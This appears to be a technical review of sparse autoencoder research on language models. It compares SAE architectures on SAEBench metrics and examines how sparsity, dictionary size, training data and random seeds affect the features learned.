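Matryoshka's lead on five of SAEBench's eight metrics looks weaker after the audit. We should disregard its leads on TPP and sparse probing. The sparse probing lead was already narrow, and it used the 1-latent version. On that version, a gap must reach 0.035 to exceed rescoring noise alone, and variation from the training seed raises that threshold a lot. The lead on SCR is probably too large to be evaluation noise, since a 30% advantage over a score of 0.26 is about 0.08, well above the 0.031 threshold for rescoring noise. But with one trained SAE per setting, we can't rule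 out a lucky seed.

That leaves RAVEL and absorption. RAVEL has very little evaluation noise and responds to the decoder, but it is sensitive to the training seed, so confirming a modest lead takes several training runs. Chanin did not audit absorption, so we have no comparable noise estimate for it, but Matryoshka's tenfold reduction is still hard to attribute to noise. Matryoshka's strongest claim is therefore that it reduces absorption, which is what it was designed to do.

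ReLU-L1's reconstruction error is 59% higher than TopK's, a difference far larger than the variation between seeds. Training seeds contributed almost nothing to the spread in explained variance among the Matryoshka variants, and the standard deviations that Korznikov and colleagues report for their fully trained SAEs are 0.001 or less. ReLU-L1's lead on 1-sparse probing at high L0 is much less secure, because it depends on one of the metrics most sensitive to the seed.

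Seed variation is low enough that even small gaps in reconstruction between TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU probably exceed it, so chance is unlikely to explain why studies rank these designs differently. Differences in the language model, training data and training recipe are more likely causes.

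## What sparsity, dictionary size and training settings change

Training an SAE of any architecture requires choosing an L0, a dictionary size, an amount of data and a training recipe. If these choices change the scores more than the architecture does, we can learn little about architecture by comparing two published SAEs with different settings.

The table below compares the sizes of these effects, using the scores Ghosh and colleagues published for their SAEs on SAEBench's metrics. The baseline is a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 latents, an L0 of 80 and 500 million training tokens. Each column shows how much the score changes when one thing changes. The column "All four architectures" shows the gap between the highest and lowest scores of ReLU-L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka at an L0 of 80 to 84.

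| Metric | All four architectures | JumpReLU instead of BatchTopK | L0 of 160 instead of 80 | 65,000 latents instead of 16,000 | 5M tokens instead of 500M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| Absorption | 0.267 | 0.042 | 0.068 | 0.157 | 0.040 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.028 | 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.252 | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.093 | 0.002 |
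| TPP, 20 latents | 0.120 | 0.006 | 0.048 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.058 | 0.017 | 0.061 | 0.034 | 0.033 |
| RAVEL | 0.089 | 0.001 | 0.046 | 0.011 | 0.018 |

Doubling L0 changes six of the seven scores more than switching from BatchTopK to JumpReLU does. But on every metric except sparse probing, the gap between the highest and lowest scores among the four architectures is larger than the effect of any setting, and one of those two scores always belongs to ReLU-L1 or Matryoshka. The architecture column slightly overstates the effect of architecture, because a range over four SAEs tends to be wider than a difference between two.

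Each score comes from one trained SAE, so many of the small entries could be noise, especially for TPP and sparse probing.

### Sparsity

The table covers only one doubling of L0. Ghosh and colleagues trained ReLU-L1 SAEs over a much wider L0 range. With 16,000 latents, raising L0 from 84 to 564 increased the RAVEL score from 0.484 to 0.594 and reduced absorption from 0.274 to 0.110, but it also lowered the automated interpretability score from 0.849 to 0.749. The changes in RAVEL and automated interpretability are larger than the gaps between the four architectures at a fixed L0. SCR varied by only 0.076 across the L0 range, compared with 0.252 between architectures.

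A mismatch in L0 can reverse a ranking. Matryoshka beats ReLU-L1 on RAVEL by 0.560 to 0.484 when both have an L0 of about 80, but a ReLU-L1 SAE with an L0 of 564 would score higher than that same Matryoshka SAE.

Karvonen and colleagues found similar trends in the SAEBench collection. A higher L0 improved reconstruction and scores on RAVEL and TPP, and it reduced absorption, while a lower L0 often improved automated interpretability scores. Sparse probing and SCR scores were sometimes best at intermediate values. TPP and RAVEL scores were best at an L0 above 400, well outside the usual range. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise, and say that no single value is best for every task.

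L0 also changes how much the architecture matters. In Ghosh and colleagues' SAEs with 65,000 latents, absorption at an L0 of 80 was 0.250 for BatchTopK and 0.020 for Matryoshka. At an L0 of 160, it was 0.077 and 0.014. Bussmann and colleagues had found 0.49 and 0.05 at an L0 of 40, with other SAEs. Matryoshka has lower absorption each time, but the gap shrinks from 0.44 to 0.23 to 0.06 as L0 rises. Choosing Matryoshka therefore helps much more if the SAE must be very sparse than if it can use 160 active latents.

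Different SAE designs can end up with different L0s even when they are trained with the same target. On Pythia-160M, Ghosh and colleagues aimed for an L0 of 80 with 65,000 latents, but the trained SAEs had an L0 of 268 for BatchTopK, 279 for Matryoshka and 322 for JumpReLU. The differences between these SAEs' scores therefore partly reflect differences in sparsity.

### An L0 that is too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that the data have a correct L0 (the average number of latents active per input), and that an SAE with a lower L0 learns the wrong features because its latents mix features that tend to occur together. Most SAE papers instead treat L0 as a trade-off, in which lowering it worsens reconstruction somewhat but does no other harm.

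The smallest example has two features at right angles, each of strength 1. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both features occur on another 40%, and neither occurs on the remaining 20%. The SAE has two latents but can use only one at a time.

Suppose each latent matches one feature exactly. The SAE reconstructs feature 1 perfectly when it occurs alone. When both features occur, the SAE can reconstruct only one, so the squared error is 1. The average error is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

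Now tilt latent 1 towards feature 2, so that it combines the two in proportions of 0.6 to 0.4. When feature 1 occurs alone, the error rises from 0 to 0.308. When both occur, it falls from 1 to 0.077. The average is

$$0.4 \times 0.308 + 0.4 \times 0.077 = 0.154$$

so training for low error favours the mixed latent, even though it matches neither feature.

This example is unusual because feature 2 never occurs without feature 1, the same hierarchy as "short" and "starts with S". An SAE with one latent for feature 1 and another for the sum of both features would have no error, and this solution is absorption. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's larger experiments, mixing also occurs without a hierarchy.

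One experiment used synthetic data from five features at right angles, each active 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. Feature 0 was correlated with the other four, which were not correlated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. Another SAE started from the correct solution but was trained with an L0 of 1.8, and its latents for the other four features each picked up a component of feature 0. The component had the same sign as the correlation, and without correlation the features did not mix. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents became so distorted that they hardly resembled the true features.

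Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error if some inputs contain more active features than the SAE can use. Consider an SAE that uses the latent for feature $i$ but leaves out feature $j$, although both are present. Tilting latent $i$ slightly towards feature $j$, by an amount $\varepsilon$, changes the average error at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\text{error}}{d\varepsilon} = -2\,P\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j]$$

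where $P$ is the probability of this situation, $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the features, and the average covers only the inputs where it happens. Strengths are positive, so the rate is always negative and a small tilt always helps.

Taken literally, the proof predicts positive mixing even between uncorrelated features, which the five-feature experiment did not show. A likely reason is that the proof assumes an SAE without biases. A decoder with a bias can add the average contribution of a left-out feature to every reconstruction. Mixing then helps only to the extent that the features are correlated, so that one predicts when the other is stronger or weaker than average.

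The larger toy model has 50 features and a true L0 of 11. SAEs with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but with an L0 of 5, every latent was affected. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE from the true features and restricted it to an L0 of 5. Its error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong features.

This is a problem for the standard comparison of architectures, which ranks them by reconstruction at a given L0. If the L0 is too low, that ranking would put a design with the correct dictionary behind one that mixes features. The best-supported difference between architectures, ReLU-L1's poor reconstruction, is a difference in reconstruction at a given L0. The toy model shows that mixing features can improve reconstruction, but not that this is why TopK reconstructs better than ReLU-L1.

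The direction in which L0 changes during training also matters. An SAE that started with an L0 of 20 and moved down to 11 learned the correct features, while one that started at 2 and moved up to 11 still had many wrong ones at the end. Mixed latents seem to be hard to undo, so starting very sparse could do damage that can't be detected from the final L0.

Nobody knows the true L0 for a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead measure the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder vectors. When many latents contain a piece of the same feature, their decoder vectors point in more similar directions, which raises this average. In the toy model with 50 features, the average was lowest at the true L0.

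The experiments used BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B with three seeds per L0. In both models, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing performance on more than 100 tasks, using 16 latents per task, also peaked at an L0 of around 200.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using a billion tokens. The two behaved alike at low L0, where both probed poorly and each SAE's decoder vectors were similar to one another. At high L0, JumpReLU probed much better than BatchTopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is because each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold. A trained BatchTopK SAE has one threshold for all its latents, so the same L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others.

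Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs are too sparse, because most of the SAEs they checked in a public collection have an L0 below 100. Their toy models are good evidence that SAEs can be too sparse, but the evidence that 200 is the right L0 for Gemma-2-2B is weaker. On layer 5, the similarity is nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and its lowest point is somewhere in that flat region, not at the bend near 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the measure is better at ruling out a bad L0 than at finding the best one.

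The number of latents a probe uses also matters. Ghosh and colleagues' BatchTopK SAE with 16,000 latents scored 0.765 on single-latent probing at an L0 of 80, but 0.704 at 160. A classifier with 16 latents can combine several partial matches, but that doesn't help someone who wants one latent per concept. This single comparison is noisy, but it is a reason not to use an L0 of 200 for every purpose.

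### Dictionary size

Across SAEBench's three dictionary sizes, larger dictionaries generally recovered more loss and had latents that were easier to describe, whatever the architecture. But absorption got worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and SCR scores fell for most architectures. The Gemma Scope SAEs, which have up to a million latents, showed the same pattern on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and their TPP scores also fell.

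The fall in SCR might be an artefact of the test, which switches off 20 latents regardless of the dictionary's size. If a larger SAE splits gender across 60 latents, switching off 20 leaves most of it in place. To check this, Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of latents they switched off from 5 to 500. Most designs without nested prefixes still did worse with 65,000 latents than with 16,000, although ReLU-L1 improved. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that splitting and absorption make it harder to isolate a concept.

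All three dictionary sizes were trained on the same 500 million tokens, so the largest dictionaries may have been the furthest from fully trained. But longer training might not reduce their absorption, because Karvonen and colleagues also found that absorption increases during training.

Absorption also rose with dictionary size in Ghosh and colleagues' SAEs. At an L0 of about 80, going from 16,000 to 65,000 latents raised it from 0.093 to 0.250 for BatchTopK and from 0.135 to 0.271 for JumpReLU. The absolute increase was much smaller for Matryoshka, from 0.007 to 0.020.

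Karvonen and colleagues report in SAEBench that Matryoshka's SCR generally improves with dictionary size. In Ghosh and colleagues' runs, it fell as the dictionary grew, from 0.459 to 0.433 at an L0 of 80 and from 0.442 to 0.352 at an L0 of 160. SCR depends heavily on the training seed, so neither trend is reliable.

The best L0 may also depend on dictionary size. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on their data with 50 features. The latents were cleanest at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features that are active at once. Even then, the latents were somewhat mixed, because an SAE with too few latents also blends correlated features. If two dictionaries of different sizes have the same L0, one may therefore be closer to its best L0 than the other.

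*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) tests two conditions that should hold if a large enough dictionary settles on one definitive list of features. Beyond some size, larger SAEs should find nothing new, and their latents shouldn't break down into simpler parts.

SAE stitching looks for new features by comparing the latents of a larger SAE with those of a smaller one. Some of the larger SAE's latents resemble ones in the smaller SAE. Others are novel, so the smaller SAE had missed some features rather than just describing them more coarsely.

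"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" trains "meta-SAEs" on the decoder vectors of an ordinary SAE to look for simpler parts. The meta-SAEs broke these vectors down into components that were themselves interpretable, so a latent in a large dictionary can be a combination of simpler features. Bussmann and colleagues applied the same kind of test to Matryoshka SAEs.

The paper concludes that training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce one set of units that suits every purpose, though it leaves open whether definitive units exist. It calls the choice of dictionary size subjective and recommends trying several sizes for the task at hand. Two SAEs with the same architecture but different dictionary sizes will already have different latents, so we need to match dictionary sizes when we compare the features of two architectures.

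### Training data

Reconstruction needs little training data. In Ghosh and colleagues' SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens instead of 5 million raised loss recovered by an average of 0.007 for BatchTopK and 0.005 for ReLU-L1. At 50 million tokens, both were 0.002 below their 500-million-token results.

Karvonen and colleagues got a similar result when they scored TopK and ReLU-L1 SAEs at several points during training, with many metrics reaching most of their final level by 50 million tokens. More data can also make a score worse. In Ghosh and colleagues' ReLU-L1 SAEs, absorption averaged 0.098 higher with 500 million tokens than with 5 million, a difference too consistent across settings to be chance.

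The features take much longer to settle. Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent from a smaller run with one from the 500-million-token SAE, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7:

| Language model | Architecture | Shared at 5M tokens | At 25M | At 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
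| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU-L1 | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| | BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU-L1 | 24% | 29% | 32% |
| | BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU-L1 | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| | BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |

Agreement is much higher without the similarity requirement. At 5 million tokens, the two pairings already agreed for 67% of the BatchTopK latents on Gemma-2-2B, but the average similarity between paired decoder vectors was only 0.45. Many latents had apparently started to move towards their final direction without getting close to it.

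ReLU-L1's lead may come partly from dead latents rather than from learning features with less data. Two of the three pairs of latents that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be an unlikely coincidence unless both runs started from the same random weights. If they did, any latent that barely moved during training would count as shared, including dead ones, and ReLU-L1 SAEs often have many dead latents.

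It is also unclear how much of the change comes from the data. Ghosh and colleagues say they kept the number of training steps fixed but used each activation only once. At their batch size, 5 million tokens fill only about 2,400 batches, while 500 million fill about 244,000. If the small runs also had fewer steps, shorter training may account for some of their missing features.

An SAE's results depend on which activations it is trained on, as well as how many. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. On Gemma-2-2B, the 5 million activation vectors picked by farthest-point sampling were on average 29% longer than those in the full data. Random selection gave better reconstruction, but farthest-point sampling gave higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of matched comparisons.

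Sparsity may explain part of that advantage. In a BatchTopK SAE with 16,000 latents trained on 50 million tokens, farthest-point sampling raised the automated interpretability score from 0.835 to 0.853, but it also lowered the measured L0 from 80 to 58. Since a lower L0 tends to raise this score, we can't attribute the whole gain to the choice of data.

### The training recipe

Two of SAEBench's December 2024 findings no longer held after Karvonen and colleagues revised the benchmark in January 2025. They improved the ReLU-L1 recipe, standardized the hyperparameters, and added Matryoshka and several other designs. ReLU-L1 had low absorption in the first release but the highest of any architecture in the second. Also in the first release, no combination of dictionary size and sparsity did well on every metric, because larger dictionaries had worse absorption and SCR. In the second, Matryoshka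 largely avoided this trade-off.

Most of the other architectures still had the trade-off after retraining, and the earlier collection did not include Matryoshka, so retraining did not cause the change.

The reversal for ReLU-L1 is harder to explain. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the old result to dead latents. Their explanation makes sense because a specific latent that never fires can't absorb anything from a general one. It also fits Ghosh and colleagues' finding that ReLU-L1 SAEs absorb more as they train on more data.

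But the absorption metric changed too. The December version counted absorption only when the main latents failed to identify the letter and a single other latent supplied at least 40% of the first-letter information. The newer version adds up the contributions of any number of latents, sets no minimum share and also counts cases where the main latents fire too weakly. The same SAE would therefore score much worse on the new metric if it spreads absorption over many latents. Scoring the old ReLU-L1 SAEs with the new metric would separate the two explanations.

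The newer ranking seems reliable for this recipe and metric. Ghosh and colleagues trained their own SAEs with a very similar recipe, and ReLU-L1 again had the most absorption. With 65,000 latents, it scored 0.518 at an L0 of 107, while BatchTopK scored 0.250 at an L0 of 81.

The number of dead latents also depends on how the weights are initialized. Karvonen and colleagues initialized each decoder as the transpose of its encoder, so each latent's encoder and decoder directions matched at the start of training. They found this important for preventing dead latents and used it for every architecture. Gao and colleagues had introduced this initialization with TopK. If a comparison used it only for TopK, the architecture would appear to provide a benefit that any of the others could also have.

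JumpReLU shows how far two recipes for the same architecture can differ. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used Anthropic's revised method, which replaces the count of active latents in the loss with

$$\sum_i \tanh\big(4\,|f_i|\,\|d_i\|\big)$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$. For a decoder vector of length one, an activation of 0.1 adds 0.38 to this sum, one of 0.5 adds 0.96 and one of 5 adds almost exactly 1. The penalty is therefore close to a count for all but the weakest activations, but it changes smoothly, so training can follow its slope. A separate term pushes dead latents back towards their thresholds.

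With this recipe, JumpReLU SAEs trained on toy data with a true L0 of 11 reached an L0 close to 11 across a wide range of penalty strengths. On Gemma-2-2B, however, L0 still varied widely with the penalty, so the user has to choose it, as with BatchTopK.

None of these studies tests the learning rate on its own. SAEBench used a shared rate of 0.0003, with a warm-up at the start and a decay over the last fifth of training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 0.0003 for BatchTopK and 0.0002 for JumpReLU, with no decay for either. The learning rate is one of several differences that could explain why JumpReLU ties with BatchTopK in one study and beats it at high L0 in another.

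## How many features reappear under a new random seed

The seed barely changes an SAE's explained variance, but it strongly affects which latents the SAE learns. To measure the effect on latents, researchers need a rule for deciding when latents from two SAEs are the same.

### Matching two dictionaries

Reordering the latents of an SAE, along with their weights, does not change what the SAE computes. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the only other exact symmetry is rescaling. Most training recipes rule that out by fixing the length of the decoder vectors, so a comparison between SAEs only has to ignore the order of their latents.

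The usual measure is the cosine similarity of two decoder vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

High similarities almost never happen by chance. Activations in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M have 768 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a similarity of about 0.04. Even if 16,384 random directions were compared with a given feature, the closest would reach only about 0.14.

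Suppose SAE A and SAE B have three latents each, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.28 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Best-match comparison takes each latent in A and finds the most similar latent in B. A1 and A2 both get B1, and A3 gets B3. With a threshold of 0.7, two of A's three latents reappear in B. (Starting from B instead, only B1 has a match.)

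The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.06. Because B1 is paired with A1, A2's similarity drops to 0.60, and only one latent in three reappears. The average similarity of the pairs is still 0.69, so an average can make the same two SAEs look much more alike than a count of matches does.

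The 0.7 threshold comes partly from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, which added latents from a larger GPT-2 SAE to a smaller one. Latents whose closest match in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity below 0.7 tended to improve its reconstruction, while those above 0.7 tended to make it worse by representing the same information twice. The paper used a threshold of 0.4 for Gemma Scope SAEs, so 0.7 is a convention. It is also fairly loose, since two vectors with a similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart.

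Matched latents with higher similarity tend to be closer in meaning. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, had a language model rate from 1 to 10 how closely the descriptions of matched latents agreed. Pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1.

### Two SAEs with 42% in common

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. (The MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately.) They trained both SAEs on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

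Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared only if the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on its partner and both similarities were at least 0.7, a strict rule that Ghosh and colleagues later adopted. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP of the much larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

The latents fell into two fairly distinct groups by similarity. Some had close counterparts, while others, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, had partners that were mostly unrelated in meaning.

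Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs with new seeds. About 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of reappearing in each new SAE, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how reproducible they are. The share found in only one SAE fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data significantly better than one that falls to zero.

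Many orphans scored well on automated interpretability, although latents that more seeds shared scored better on average. One orphan fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its closest available partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose picked such examples for a high score in one SAE and a low score in the other, so the examples show that interpretable orphans exist but not how common they are.

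Paulo and Belrose cite earlier reports that over 90% of latents reappeared in ReLU-L1 SAEs trained on GPT-2, and suggest that smaller dictionaries and a different architecture explain the higher overlap. Size is a doubtful explanation for at least one of these reports. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found that ReLU-L1 SAEs with different seeds learned similar features, and their dictionaries had 46,080 latents. Only about 26,000 were alive in the layer they studied most closely, but that is still not a small dictionary, so the architecture is a more likely cause.

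Braun and colleagues also trained SAEs only to preserve the language model's final predictions, not to reconstruct its activations. Two such SAEs with different seeds learned quite different features. Adding a loss term that made the activations in later layers match the originals restored the similarity between seeds. The training objective can therefore change how much the seed affects the learned features.

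### Ninety-six SAEs

With two or three seeds, a latent either matches or it doesn't. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, so that they could estimate a probability for each latent. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, a $k$ of 64 and a billion training tokens in the same order. For a latent $i$ in one SAE, the reappearance rate is

$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of the other 95 SAEs with a best match of at least 0.7}}{95}$$

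On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it has a match in at least 95% of them (91 or more) and unstable if it has a match in at most 5% (4 or fewer). About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The other 38% were in between, although they describe this group as relatively small. Given the overall average, latents in this middle group had matches in about 60% of the other SAEs.

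Unstable latents respond to parts of words more often than stable ones do, and to phrases less often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of descriptions for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. A typical unstable latent fires on words that start with "Tor", and a typical stable one fires on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. In 88 of 100 cases, GPT-5 could tell from the description alone whether a latent was stable.

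Gerasimov and colleagues compared the importance of stable and unstable latents by switching off random sets of each and measuring how much explained variance fell. They switched off four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents fire on fewer tokens (0.18% against 0.44%) and are less often very active. Firing rates alone would justify a ratio of only 2.4 to 1. Switching off the stable latents still reduced explained variance substantially, while switching off four times as many unstable ones changed it only slightly. The language model's predictions followed the same pattern when it ran on the altered reconstructions.

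This is good evidence that stable latents do most of the reconstruction in these SAEs. It may also help explain the instability, since training barely constrains a latent's exact direction if that latent hardly affects the error. But the most important latents are not always the most reproducible. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that in models where a single direction accounts for at least 93% of the variance in the activations, the 50 most important latents of TopK SAEs were shared less often than the average latent. Neither of the two Gemma models in the study showed this reversal.

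Gerasimov and colleagues also built an SAE from reproducible latents. They pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance rates, and briefly trained the result on about 2 million tokens. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had similar benchmark scores, for example 0.673 against 0.656 on 1-sparse probing, so the unstable latents were not essential for good reconstruction. But some of the selected latents became less reproducible during training, which suggests that directions that differ between runs can still reduce reconstruction error a little.

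A last control used a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. SAEs trained on its activations had far fewer stable latents, and unstable ones dominated over a wide range of similarity thresholds. Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed that descriptions of these latents could still get high scores, as Heap and colleagues had found for other random models. Reproducibility separates a trained model from a random one much better than those scores do. It must therefore depend on structure the language model has learned, not just on how SAEs are trained.

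### Sparsity, width and training length

Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs share fewer latents when $k$, the number of active latents, is larger. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, raising $k$ from 32 to 80 lowered the proportion of stable latents from 62% to 50% and raised the proportion of unstable ones from 5% to 12%. This is probably because an SAE with more active latents can write the same activation as a sum in more ways.

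Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, pushed $k$ much further. They trained three TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents at each of three values of $k$ on Pythia-70m, and counted the latents in one SAE that had a match in both of the others:

| $k$ | Latents with a match in both other SAEs | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64% | 0.2% |
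| 128 | 56% | 1.4% |
| 256 | 3% | 69% |

Dead latents explain only part of the collapse at 256 active latents, because even among the latents that fire, just 16% had a match in both. This model's activations have only 512 dimensions, so 256 active latents is hardly sparse.

Dictionary size has a less consistent effect. Paulo and Belrose report that larger dictionaries share a smaller proportion of their latents. Gerasimov and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and layer, increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents. The stable share fell in seven combinations and rose in the other two, layer 4 of GPT-2 and layer 4 of Pythia-160M. Most of the changes were modest, but in layer 7 of Pythia-160M the unstable share jumped from 6% to 47%.

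Longer training makes SAEs more alike, but not identical. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens, the unstable share of features fell quickly and then levelled off at about 8%. It was already 8% or 10% at one billion tokens (they report both figures for what appears to be the same setup), so the next 9 billion tokens made little difference. The stable share kept growing, but at a slowing rate.

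All three teams fixed the order of the training data, so their results measure only the effect of the initial weights. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compares this effect with that of data order, using a stricter threshold of 0.9. After about 200 million activations, SAEs with different seeds had a match for 20% of their latents. Two SAEs that started from the same weights but saw the data in a different order had a match for 30%, and that figure had been falling during training. Data order alone can therefore make two SAEs learn different latents, and the published figures probably overstate how much two completely independent runs would agree.

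### Why one study finds 42% and another 75%

The two headline figures measure the same kind of thing. Averaging the reappearance rate over all latents gives the share that a typical pair of SAEs has in common. But the studies differ in almost every other respect:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 |
| Position | Output of the sixth MLP | Residual stream at layer 7 |
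| Latents | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 1 billion |
| Vectors compared | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
| Matching | One-to-one | Best match |
| Average share in common | 42% | 75% |

Each layer of the language model adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The residual stream therefore contains the contributions of all earlier layers, while an MLP's output contains only that MLP's contribution.

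Requiring one-to-one matches has little effect on how many features reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their analysis with the Hungarian algorithm and got nearly the same set of matched latents, with an overlap of 98%. Paulo and Belrose found that switching to best matches left the share of features that matched almost unchanged. The problem in the three-latent example above seldom arises in real dictionaries.

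The choice of language model and the dictionary size can't explain the gap either. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on three layers of Pythia-160M, and between 53% and 57% of those latents were stable. Stable latents reappear at least 95% of the time, so the average share in common must be at least 50% in each layer, which is above 42% even without counting the less reproducible latents. The difference in training length would narrow the gap, because Paulo and Belrose trained for longer.

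The remaining differences that could explain the gap are the SAE's position in the model, the value of $k$ and the requirement that encoder vectors also match. Paulo and Belrose found that MLP latents overlapped more than residual-stream latents in GPT-2, but not in Pythia, so position could matter here. Neither study reports how many latents match on decoder vectors but not on encoder vectors, which would show how much of the gap comes from the stricter rule. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a loose and a strict count for its own SAEs, and it would be sensible for other studies to do the same.

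Song and colleagues argue that reproducible features are achievable, because TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M had a consistency of 0.80. This number looks higher than the previous two, but it is the average similarity of one-to-one pairs, not a share of latents. They also chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so the result shows what careful tuning can achieve rather than what to expect by default. Common features were more consistent than rare ones. Latents that fired on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million had an average similarity of 0.51, while the most active group averaged 0.96.

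### Whether matched latents do the same thing

Two latents can add the same direction to the reconstruction but fire on different tokens. Lim and colleagues checked whether this happened with the stable latents in their SAEs. The activity of a latent and its best match had a median correlation of 0.90 over the test tokens, while the correlation with the second-best match was close to zero. Latents whose decoder vectors match well therefore usually respond to the same text.

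Requiring matched latents to have the same effect on the model is a harder test. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) applied it to SAEs trained on two image models. Li removed a latent's contribution, separately removed the contribution of its match from another seed, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of one-to-one pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the pairs or used SAEs with random decoder vectors.

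These pairs include latents with poor matches, so a low pass rate is not surprising. But Li's formula also shows that a similarity of 0.7 is too low for two latents to be interchangeable. At the layer where the SAE sits, the relative squared difference between the contributions of two latents is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the decoder vectors, $\rho$ measures how well the two patterns of activity agree, and $r$ is the ratio of their strengths. If both latents fire on exactly the same tokens with the same strength, then $r = \rho = 1$, and a decoder similarity of 0.7 gives a difference of 0.6. The limit of 0.25 requires a similarity of at least 0.875. Researchers who want to reuse an intervention from one SAE in another need a much closer match than the usual studies demand.

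### A choice of basis, or no unique features?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up a model's activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* supports a similar view with different evidence. Its meta-SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into components including science, famous people and Germany. The activations don't determine whether Einstein should count as one feature or several.

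Gerasimov and colleagues suggest a milder explanation for much of the instability. Different SAEs may find the same region of activation space but describe it with different sets of directions, called bases, much as two maps of a city can use differently angled grids.

Unstable latents occupy fewer dimensions than stable ones, and they occupy similar dimensions in every run. For equally large sets, the effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of vectors spreads over, was about 450 to 500 for unstable latents and about 620 for stable ones, out of 768. The main directions of the unstable latents in one SAE also accurately described the unstable latents in other SAEs. A classifier trained to recognize unstable latents from one SAE's decoder vectors worked about equally well on another SAE.

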